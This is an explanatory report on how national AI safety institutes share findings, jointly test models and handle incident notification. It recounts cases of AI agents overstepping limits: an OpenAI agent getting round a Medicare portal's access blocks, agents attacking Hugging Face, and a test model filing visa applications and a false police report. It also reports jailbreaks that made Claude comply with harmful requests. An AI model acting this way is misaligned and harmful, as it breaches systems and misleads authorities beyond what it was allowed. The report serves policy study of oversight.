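# How national AI safety institutes notify, test with and review one another

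## The institutes, their network, and what coordination can mean

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain opened the first in 2023, and around ten governments now run one. Most of the models they test are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The companies that build the models also test them, and an institute gives its government the technical staff to check the companies' results, which it would otherwise have little choice but to take on trust.

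The institutes' daily work is more like a laboratory's than an inspectorate's. Staff get access to a model, set it tasks and score what it does. Some tasks measure what the model can do, such as finding a weakness in a piece of software or predicting how a biological molecule will behave. Others measure how well its safeguards hold against attacks such as jailbreaks (wordings that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in a web page or file that the model reads). *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* (2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, lists all of these among the American institute's work. It also lists a good deal of work on the tests themselves, including whether a benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks) is statistically valid and how much uncertainty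 to attach to a score. Each test produces a finding that the model could or could not do something under the conditions tested.

### Three institutes with different powers

UK AISI, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, grew out of a 2023 taskforce and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models before and after release by agreement with their developers, and it cannot compel a company to hand one over. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from the European think tank CFG, describes the British model as relying on companies' voluntary commitments and the institute's good relations with them. Some developers told CFG that they had chosen to work with UK AISI because it did the best work. The brief acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal, but it is consistent with the institute's funding. The government had put more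 than £100 million into it, more than any other government had given its own institute. An institute without legal powers has to give companies a reason to work with it, and has to keep good relations with them even when it criticises their models.

CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST and also works by voluntary agreement. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and reported that CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little about a model's capabilities when it refuses to answer. Experts from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Security Agency can take part through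 a taskforce that CAISI convenes, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST hopes the agreements will lead companies to make "voluntary product improvements".

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the institute's mandate under its new name, with national security as a concern throughout. (This report uses the older abbreviation, CAISI, for the body under all its names.) CAISI's evaluations of American models are meant to focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses the systems of "adversary" countries and looks for backdoors in them. Abroad, it represents US interests and guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. CAISI therefore compares testing methods with European colleagues while under instructions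 to resist the kind of rules those colleagues may be enforcing.

The EU AI Office differs from the other institutes in that it is part of the European Commission and its main job is to enforce the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, against developers of general-purpose models. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine developers that don't comply. In 2024 CFG found no other institute with regulatory powers and argued that the AI Office was not really a safety institute. The Commission had given it an institute's duties only after setting it up, and more than 100 days after its launch its AI safety unit still had no head, while London and Washington had filled similar posts sooner. The staffing complaint is now two years old, but the structural concern is more relevant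 today because the office has to win the confidence of companies that it may later have to fine.

Suppose all three tested one model and found that it gave real help to someone planning a cyberattack. UK AISI could tell the developer, tell ministers, and perhaps publish the finding. CAISI could do the same and bring in the defence and intelligence agencies. Only the EU AI Office could open a legal case.

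### Findings rather than licences

The difference matters for coordination because people who write about institutes "reviewing each other's decisions" often have a licensing authority in mind. An aviation regulator certifies an aircraft, and a foreign counterpart can question that decision. When UK AISI or CAISI finishes testing a model, nobody issues a certificate. The developer decides whether to release the model, and the institute at most influences that decision. CFG writes that institutes guide regulation but do not make it. In most cases, then, an institute makes no decision that it could notify others of or that a counterpart could review.

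Institutes do make smaller choices that others can examine. They decide which model to test and for which dangers, how hard to push it to show what it can do (which can change the result a good deal), what a middling score means, and whether to tell the public. A foreign colleague could usefully object to any of these choices. But the objection would concern the quality of the research, and even if the institute accepted it in full, the model might stay on sale unchanged.

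### The Network

The institutes' common forum began with the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, which a group of governments issued at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. On 21 November 2024, institutes and offices from ten jurisdictions met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had joined the Seoul statement but were not among the ten.

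The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' founding *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the members as "technical organisations" and sets out four fields of work: research, testing, guidance on how to interpret tests, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. The members only "plan" and "intend" to act, they qualify each promise to share with "as appropriate", and none of them took on an obligation. The American hosts still hoped the network would help avoid a patchwork of national governance and save members from duplicating one another's work, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024). The US institute was the first chair. When the launch meeting opened, the members had yet to discuss the network's governance, its structure and how often it would meet.

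In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* called this a "re-focus" that reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, placed it in a series of similar changes. UK AISI had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025, and the US institute dropped the word later that year. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* (2026) linked the US change to the Trump administration's turn away from safety. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation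 science* described the network's new name as a shift from a narrower concern with institutional safety frameworks to rigorous and comparable evaluation methods.

These readings are compatible. The founding text referred to suggesting solutions to risks "in order to minimize harm". By February 2026, the American aims in the Network were to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, with "gold-standard measurement science" as the common ground, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Since San Diego, the members have produced two documents about measurement, first a list of agreed practices for automated tests and then a guidance document for outside evaluators, the first of its kind from the Network. Agreeing on how to run a test does not mean that they agree on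 whether any given model is safe enough to release. They never undertook to agree on that in 2024, so the members gave up less by changing the Network's name than it seems.

The membership has not changed. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published on 23 July after the Network met in Seoul, lists the same ten members, and no later announcement of a member joining or leaving has been found. The United Kingdom leads as Network Coordinator, a role that UK AISI described in February as its own for 2026. The Network appears to have no secretariat. Neither the mission statement nor the July publication mentions one, and the coordinator seems to do that work. The Network's activity between meetings therefore depends on what the member institutes can spare, and one of the two most prominent institutes has had a bad year.

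In April 2026 the government hired a director for CAISI and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). On 29 September President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's term for AI (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order is probably the reason for the institute's newest name. It did not change historical documents, so older papers still carry the previous name. Two weeks later, CNA published a news-agency report of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). The report relies on an unnamed official cited by another outlet.

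The Associated Press published the fullest account in November. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) found that CAISI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had asked CAISI to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that politicians would alter or mute CAISI's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more standing and perhaps more money. Either way, foreign institutes that want to compare results with CAISI have less published work to use, and its leadership may soon change.

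### Five ways to coordinate

"Cooperation" covers activities that have little in common, and it helps to keep five of them apart.

Notification means that one authority tells others about a finding, an incident or a decision, whether or not it is required to. For example, a food agency notifies neighbouring countries when it warns them that it has found salmonella in a batch of chocolate. Those countries can then decide whether to act on the warning.

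In a joint evaluation, two or more institutes test the same model under an agreed plan. If their results differ, they can go back to the same test and check it together.

Peer comment consists of written remarks by counterparts on a draft, as when a teacher sends an exam paper to a colleague at another school for notes. The drafter may have to answer the remarks or may be free to ignore them, depending on what the two sides agreed. The commenter sees only the draft.

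Peer review goes further, with counterparts from other countries examining an authority's work or judgement. Surgeons review in this sense when they go through another hospital's case files after a run of deaths and say what they would have done differently. Governments also use the phrase for exercises that amount to an exchange of presentations.

Mutual recognition means accepting another country's test or approval in place of one's own. For example, a driver whose licence is valid abroad does not have to take a second test there. This form of coordination saves the most work but requires the most trust, because the accepting country does not do its own check. It also requires a specific result or approval to accept. Institutes could recognise one another's test results, but there are hardly any approvals to recognise because models are not licensed.

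### What counts as substantive review

Participants can follow a procedure exactly and still achieve nothing. If an authority circulates its report, gives its counterparts a week, and closes the file after they all reply "no comments", the result may be only formal compliance. In a substantive review, the reviewers have the evidence, skill and time to find a fault, and their findings can change the outcome. The two can look alike from outside, so the later sections apply the same five questions to every arrangement. This test was devised for this reference. No institute has adopted it, and another author might distinguish the two differently.

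1. *Does the reviewer see the evidence?* For a model test, that means the tasks, the settings, the record of what the model did and, best of all, access to the model. From a summary, a reviewer can check the reasoning but has to take the results on trust. Company secrets get in the way here, and so does the classified testing that CAISI's agreements allow.
2. *Does it have the skill and time?* Few people have run demanding tests on the newest models, and most of them work for a handful of employers. The gap in funding between the British institute and the American one gives some idea of how unequal the members are.
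3. *Does it speak before the decision?* Where an institute takes no decision, the moment that counts is the publication of its finding or the release of the model, whichever the review is supposed to affect. Comments that come later may still improve the next test.
4. *Must it be answered?* A duty to answer is a duty to give reasons, in writing, for accepting or rejecting a point. It does not oblige anyone to agree. Without it, the cheapest response to an awkward comment is silence.
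5. *Can a changed result be shown?* The change might be a corrected score, a rewritten conclusion, a stronger safeguard or a later release date. This is the hardest question to answer from public documents, and a "no" is weak evidence on its own, since an institute that expects colleagues to read its records may take more care from the start. Years of review without one visible change are harder to excuse.

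Whether a reviewer sees the evidence matters more than whether anyone has to reply. A reviewer who sees it can be useful even when nobody is obliged to answer, but a right to an answer does little for a reviewer who never does.

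## Notification: what institutes tell one another, and when

Notification requires less of governments than any other form of coordination, because the recipients don't need access to the model or an agreement on how to test it. The hard part is deciding when an institute has to tell the others, and the Network's founding text leaves that to each member.

### What the members promised to share

In their mission statement, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes plan to share "the most relevant results, as appropriate" of their research. Their work on testing "may include" sharing results from domestic evaluations, as appropriate. They also intend to share information and technical tools with countries at every level of development, "where appropriate". The wording is weakest for test results, although new test results are probably what a foreign institute would most want.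 The statement does not mention incidents, cases where an AI system has already done something harmful or unauthorised.

The phrase "as appropriate" in the mission statement lets whichever institute holds the information decide whom to tell and when. Suppose UK AISI found in March that a new model could help an amateur break into a hospital's network. It could call all its counterparts that evening, tell only CAISI, or wait and publish a paper in the autumn, and any of these would comply with the mission statement. The statement contains no trigger (an event that obliges a member to send a notice), no deadline and no named office to receive notices. Nor does it require a counterpart that receives a notice to reply. Governments have written such clauses elsewhere, including several in European data protection and product law.

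The two documents that the members have published since then concern how to run tests, so they are unlikely to contain a duty to notify. Pairs of institutes may have agreed more in private, and staff who know one another can call without a formal agreement, but outsiders cannot check whether they do. Informal calls also depend on people staying in their jobs, and CAISI's recent directors have not stayed in theirs.

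### Thurnherr's three tiers

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, tried to replace "as appropriate" with a standard officials could apply. She wrote for the British and American institutes because the leading developers are in their countries, so these two hold much of the information other institutes want.

She begins with what the two institutes would gain. If institutes agree on methods and standards, companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Openness also builds trust, which the two may need later for harder kinds of cooperation. Both are short of staff, so they benefit when other institutes can take on new work instead of repeating theirs.

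If sharing would probably bring one of these gains, the official also asks whether the information is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance research into more capable systems or endanger national security. If both answers are clearly no, the institute shares the information with the whole Network by default. If the answers are unclear, it decides case by case, according to its country's priorities. If the risk is clear, it withholds the information from the Network for now, though it may still tell a trusted ally. Thurnherr sorted fourteen kinds of information this way.

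| Thurnherr's advice | Kinds of information | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons on running an institute; standards for evaluations; standards for managing risk; testing software, such as UK AISI's Inspect; definitions of an AI incident | Helps other institutes at little risk |
| Decide case by case | Early research results; results of pre-deployment testing, once the model is out; results of tests after release; detailed test methods; risk estimates and forecasts | Useful, but the danger depends on the detail |
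| Keep from the Network | Results of pre-deployment testing before release; access to unreleased models; model weights and other company secrets; reports of cyberattacks on developers | A leak could help competitors, hostile states or thieves |

Thurnherr would withhold a model's test results before its release, because a leak could help the developer's competitors and make the developer lose trust in the institute. After release she would consider sharing them, though the developer may still object to the detail. She would withhold reports of cyberattacks on developers, because they can reveal a company's weaknesses to thieves, but she allows that a less detailed version could go to the Network.

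This scheme is specific enough for an official to use, unlike "as appropriate". But it gives other institutes the standards early and the findings late. They would normally hear that a model was dangerous once it was on sale, when they could warn their own governments but not influence the release. This is because Thurnherr asked what serves Britain and the United States. An institute in Seoul or Nairobi, where citizens may use the model from the first day, would probably choose a different rule for what to share before release.

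Thurnherr expects the scheme to need frequent revision. Her categories are broad, and test results on some topics may be much more sensitive than on others. If the two institutes gained the power to make companies hand over information, they would also have less need to protect their relationships with those companies. She names three drawbacks that her scheme leaves out. Sharing takes staff time. An institute that has shared its strategy may find it harder to change course. And if institutes rely on each other's results to avoid duplication, nobody may repeat a test that was wrong. This last drawback deserves more weight than she gives it, because repeating a test is one of the few ways to catch a mistake in it.

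### Trade secrets, classified findings and dangerous details

UK AISI and CAISI see unreleased models because developers let them. Thurnherr expects a company to tell its institute less the next time if its secrets are shared too widely, and an institute without legal powers may not even know what to ask for. The Network's membership probably adds to developers' worry because it includes the EU AI Office, which can fine them. A cautious company lawyer would assume that a finding sent to all the members might end up in an enforcement file. An institute could ask developers in advance which results it may pass on, but that would give the companies a veto over what foreign governments learn about their products.

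Classified findings are harder to share, because a developer's permission is not enough to release them. CAISI can share findings from its classified tests only with people who have the right clearance, in countries with which the United States exchanges such material. If CAISI sends no notice about a model, the other members cannot tell whether it found nothing or found something it is not allowed to disclose.

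Some information is dangerous to share. Testers learn whether a model can help with a cyberattack by looking for prompts and tools that bring out the ability, so a full record of a successful test is partly a set of instructions for getting that help. Thurnherr points out that even the result alone can do harm by drawing rivals or criminals to a line of research they had not thought promising. A thief could use a risk estimate to decide which model is worth stealing. An institute also cannot simply share safety research and hold back the rest, because work that makes a model safer often makes it more reliable too.

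Institutes can reduce all three problems by putting less detail in their notices. UK AISI might send one sentence saying that a named model gave more help with cyberattacks than its testers consider safe. Another country's institute could respond by running its own test. But without UK AISI's tasks or the record of what the model did, it could not check the original test and would have to take the result on trust.

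### Proposals for warning of incidents

The case for speed is stronger after an incident, because the harm has begun and another country may be next. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) makes a specific proposal. The essay followed the scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. From December 2025, Grok produced thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people, some of them children. Malaysia and Indonesia banned it, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, French authorities raided offices in Paris, and California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter. xAI then blocked such images only where they were illegal.

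Just Security proposes a standing Rapid Response Network of AI safety institutes. When an AI system had caused harm in more than one country, the institutes would have to share what they knew about it with one another within 24 to 48 hours. India and China, which are not members of the present Network, would take part. The major economies would also sign notification agreements. When a regulator in one country identified a widespread harm, its counterparts would have to respond as far as their own laws allow, with a minimum response that every signatory could manage. Unlike the mission statement, the plan specifies a trigger, a deadline, recipients and a duty to respond.

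The Grok case is a poor argument for the proposal, however. By the essay's own account, the major jurisdictions responded within days. They already knew what the chatbot was doing, because anyone could see the pictures online. None of them had power over xAI outside its own borders, and faster notices between institutes would not have given them that power. Most institutes have no power over developers at home either. The duty to respond would have mattered more in that case than the 48-hour deadline, but governments would also find that duty the hardest part to accept. The trigger needs work as well, because a popular chatbot is used almost everywhere and nearly any harm it does crosses a border.

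Notification between institutes is more useful when the public cannot see the incident. In October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of cyberattacks. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), the body would set standards for containing such systems during testing and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which the scientists want to open to the public eventually. An institute could search the registry for patterns across companies and years, but it would be little help during an attack unless someone also had a duty to file quickly.

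### What Washington requires, and what it agreed with Beijing

Institutes can tell one another only about incidents they know of, and the developer usually knows first. On 9 October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to Rozen at Reuters. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. The model had also sent a false report of a killing to the Philadelphia police, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The task force wanted such reports immediately and warned it would not tolerate delay.

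The statement did not set out what would happen to a company that reported late. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the task force also gave no means of checking compliance. Eight days after the statement, the task force's head, Jay Clayton, gave an interview, and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) described mandatory reporting as something the group was still considering. The task force has 120 days from 4 October, until about the start of February 2027, to make recommendations. Its charter requires it to work within the government's existing powers, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The American "rule" of October is therefore a White House demand with no published regulation behind it. Companies that need the administration's goodwill may well obey, but the demand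 covers what they tell the US government and the organisations affected. These accounts do not mention any requirement to inform institutes abroad.

The United States has one bilateral agreement on telling a foreign government about AI incidents, and it is with China. Officials from the two countries first held high-level talks on AI's dangers in 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that a follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024 went badly because the Chinese delegation dismissed the American worries as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Interest revived in May 2026, after the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems had alarmed both governments. On 25 September, at the end of a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would set up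 a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

The White House document left open which agencies would run the channel, how it would work and which incidents would call for its use, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution on which incidents the channel might cover. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, often online) getting into websites or other online systems without permission. Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that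 each government needs a domestic system that requires its companies to report incidents before the two can agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought existing safety institutes might house the technical staff for this.

The channel's purpose is also narrower than an institute's would be. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites researcher Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if an American company's agent strayed into a Chinese power grid, Washington would need to convince Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. A call between officials can do that without any exchange of test results.

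In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China "are establishing" the channel, according to a paraphrase in Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for more communication on AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said the two had agreed on human control over military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Judging by public statements, the two countries had still only agreed to build the channel at the start of December 2026. The presidents were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen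 even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### The Medicare files, day by day

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending for an evaluation. When the portal blocked access to some of the information it was looking for, the agent found a way around the blocks. It accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government called the impact minor.

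The case is useful because the Australian government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to reconstruct the dates up to 19 September.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
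| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (the cyber intelligence agency) and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
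| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public in New York | 97 |

Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, as it still was in California, which is why some reports count 84 days before the email.

OpenAI had no duty to send that email. Australian law left disclosure of such incidents entirely to the companies, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, and both OpenAI and Anthropic later told parliament that they would welcome an obligation. OpenAI said it spent the four weeks between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported. On 16 September it published its own framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, cases that affect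 a third party go on a "Slow Track", with a first public notice "as soon as possible", a phrase that sets no fixed deadline.

On 19 September, someone in the office of Katy Gallagher, the Australian minister responsible for Services Australia, texted the agency's head of information security to ask whether he had involved the AI Safety Institute. He had not, because his team had been busy verifying the breach and limiting the damage. The minister's office suggested briefing the institute on the Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute's general manager contacted him soon afterwards. Nobody in the exchange wrote as though a rule required the briefing, or mentioned anything the institute might contribute.

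As for telling institutes abroad, the Australian institute had only the mission statement to go by, which does not cover incidents.

The effect of a 48-hour rule would have depended heavily on who had to tell whom. Under Just Security's proposal, institutes would exchange data with one another. If the 48 hours had started when Australia's institute learned of the breach on 19 September, its counterparts would have heard by 21 September, three days before newspapers reported it. If Services Australia had been required to tell the institute within 48 hours of finding the email, the institute would have known of the breach about six days earlier. A duty on the developer would have gained much more time. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 48 hours of recording it, the Australian government would have known by 14 August, almost four weeks sooner. Services Australia could then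 have taken a vulnerable portal offline in August, and other governments could have started searching their own logs for similar visits.

A notification deadline assumes that everyone agrees when it starts. OpenAI could have argued that it did not know of a breach until it had checked the facts, and Services Australia needed four days to confirm the weakness after finding the email. A short deadline works only if the first notice may be incomplete and the sender can correct it later. The Medicare case would have met Triolo's threshold for notification, which is unauthorised access by an agent, but not Chan's, which is serious physical or economic harm.

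OpenAI did not record the breach for 54 days, and a notification deadline would not have shortened that delay. The company found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Only closer monitoring by the developer could have revealed the breach in June. OpenAI then emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, and the message sat there for almost 36 hours. A deadline would not have prevented this either, so a duty to notify has to name an office where someone is watching for notices.

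The tabled messages also show that the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement", and that the minister's staff worried that the company would announce it first. A duty to tell nine other institutes within two days would have conflicted with their wish to control disclosure. If institutes may share only what their governments find convenient, they are most likely to withhold embarrassing incidents.

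CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that on 10 November Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a review into the breach, and said they included mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents by AI companies. The review's own wording seems to have been softer: according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays the Guardian, the government is to "consider" a duty to report within a set time. Nobody had yet said how long companies would have, though those that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government plans to bring in the legislation in 2027. The duties described so far would require companies to report to the Australian government.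 They would close the longest gap in the Medicare case that a deadline could close, but would not oblige Australia's institute to tell its counterparts abroad.

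## Joint evaluations of a single model by two institutes

In a joint evaluation, an institute can compare a counterpart's findings with its own instead of taking them on trust. UK AISI and CAISI have published three joint evaluations. Their agreement to test models together predates the Network by several months.

### The agreement of April 2024

Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023, the month of the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. On 1 April 2024, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises its main elements and calls it "a more detailed basis" for the partnership. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, the two sides agreed to test advanced models jointly, share research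 and access to models, and let experts move between them.

The UK government (2024) announced plans for at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model. Such an exercise would have been the easiest kind to check, because either institute can test a public model without the developer's permission and repeat the other's tests months later. But the first two joint evaluations the institutes published were of unreleased models.

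In June 2024, a forerunner to joint testing took place, in which one institute notified the other of its results. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) quotes a statement by Anthropic that UK AISI had tested a near-final version of that model and shared the results with its American counterpart. Stein-Perlman suspected that UK AISI had only shallow access to the model. By October, UK AISI had "begun to operationalise joint testing" with the Americans, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

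### From access to publication

The two evaluations of late 2024 followed nearly the same steps. The developer gave both institutes access to the model for "a limited period" before release. Neither joint report gives the number of days, but *Early lessons* includes UK AISI's estimates of how long different kinds of tests take. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a write-up. Tests with some manual work take another week or two. The most thorough tests, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, can take several weeks. The joint reports consist mostly of automated tests, so the institutes probably worked at the shorter end of this range.

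The institutes then agreed on subject areas, but each ran its own tests within them. Staff first ran a set of practice tasks and read the records of what the model had done, looking for faults in the set-up that made the model seem weaker than it was. They corrected the faults and ran the full set. With OpenAI's o1, some problems remained after the full run, so staff went back to the practice tasks and then ran everything again.

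The institutes then compared their results, but they published less about this step than about any other. In the report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI (2024) wrote that they had run "independent tests" while working together on methods and how to interpret the findings. They gave the developer their initial findings before the model's release and published afterwards. The report on Claude came out on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the model, and the report on o1 on 18 December, 13 days after the model.

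### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, in four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. They compared it with its earlier version and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The report on o1, also by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), covers the first three areas and adds the upgraded Claude to the comparison models.

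Most of the cyber tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a target system and find a hidden string of characters. UK AISI used 47. It took 15 from a public competition and had 32 developed privately, partly so that no model could have seen them in training. CAISI used Cybench, a public set of 40. The cyber scores in the table are the share of challenges that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. In MLAgentBench, a model has to improve a machine-learning program, and scores run from 0% for no improvement to 100% for the best human result. The last two rows give ordinary success rates.

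| Test and institute | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber challenges, non-expert level (UK AISI) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber challenges, apprentice level (UK AISI) | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| Cybench (CAISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| MLAgentBench (CAISI) | 57% | 46% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
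| General reasoning (UK AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In biology, CAISI used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work and compared the models' scores with those of human experts with doctorates. Claude did worse than the experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures, about as well at reading tables, and slightly better at questions on DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools. o1 came close to the experts on the sequence questions. UK AISI also tested both models in biology but did not publish those findings.

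The safeguards results for Claude were the most worrying. CAISI found that variants of publicly known jailbreaks got the model to comply with most harmful requests in every category it tested. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Both noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models.

The safeguards tests also include the closest thing in either report to one institute checking the other's work. CAISI tested a jailbreak that UK AISI had developed privately for the earlier Claude, using the same categories of harmful requests from a public set. In UK AISI's run, the upgraded Claude had complied with 78% of the requests at the first attempt. CAISI used a different automated grader, which scored answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and at least half of the answers received a 4 or a 5. The two measures are not directly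 comparable, but both teams found that nearly the same attack worked.

The institutes warned against taking these results as an indication of whether a model was safe or appropriate to release. They had spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost, so a determined user with a bigger budget might get more out of the model. In the first evaluation, they had tuned their software for Claude, which could have produced arbitrary differences between its results and those of the OpenAI models. UK AISI also reported that, in its software tests, it had run some tasks fewer times than intended and might have counted some technical failures as failures of the model.

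The caveats about o1 went further. The institutes tested an early version that made mistakes in using tools and formatting its answers, and that lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public version. They adapted their software to help the model recover from its mistakes, but warned that a better-optimised version might score higher. UK AISI added that it did not have time to assess the upper limit of o1's abilities in cyberattacks.

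The two institutes also ranked o1 and Claude differently on cyber tasks. On CAISI's challenges, o1 came first, 10 points ahead of Claude, but on UK AISI's non-expert challenges it came 11 points behind Claude. The difference may mean little, because CAISI gave each of its scores an uncertainty of about eight points either way, and UK AISI found most of its own differences to be within the margin of error. The choice of tasks may also explain part of it, since the three Cybench challenges that only o1 solved were all in cryptography. Either institute could have looked into this by running the other's challenges on both models. The joint report presents both sets of results but does not discuss the discrepancy.

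### Kimi K3

After the o1 evaluation, the institutes published no joint evaluation for 19 months. UK AISI's list, which runs to late October 2026, includes three with CAISI, of Claude, o1 and Kimi K3. During those months, UK AISI published its own evaluations, including those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also signed an agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026 to work on good practice in testing and share findings, and issued a joint statement with Germany in June, but the list includes no test of a single model with either country. Other pairs of institutes may have tested models together, and UK AISI and CAISI may have done so without publishing. The next section covers the exercises by the whole Network, which involved more institutes and had a different purpose.

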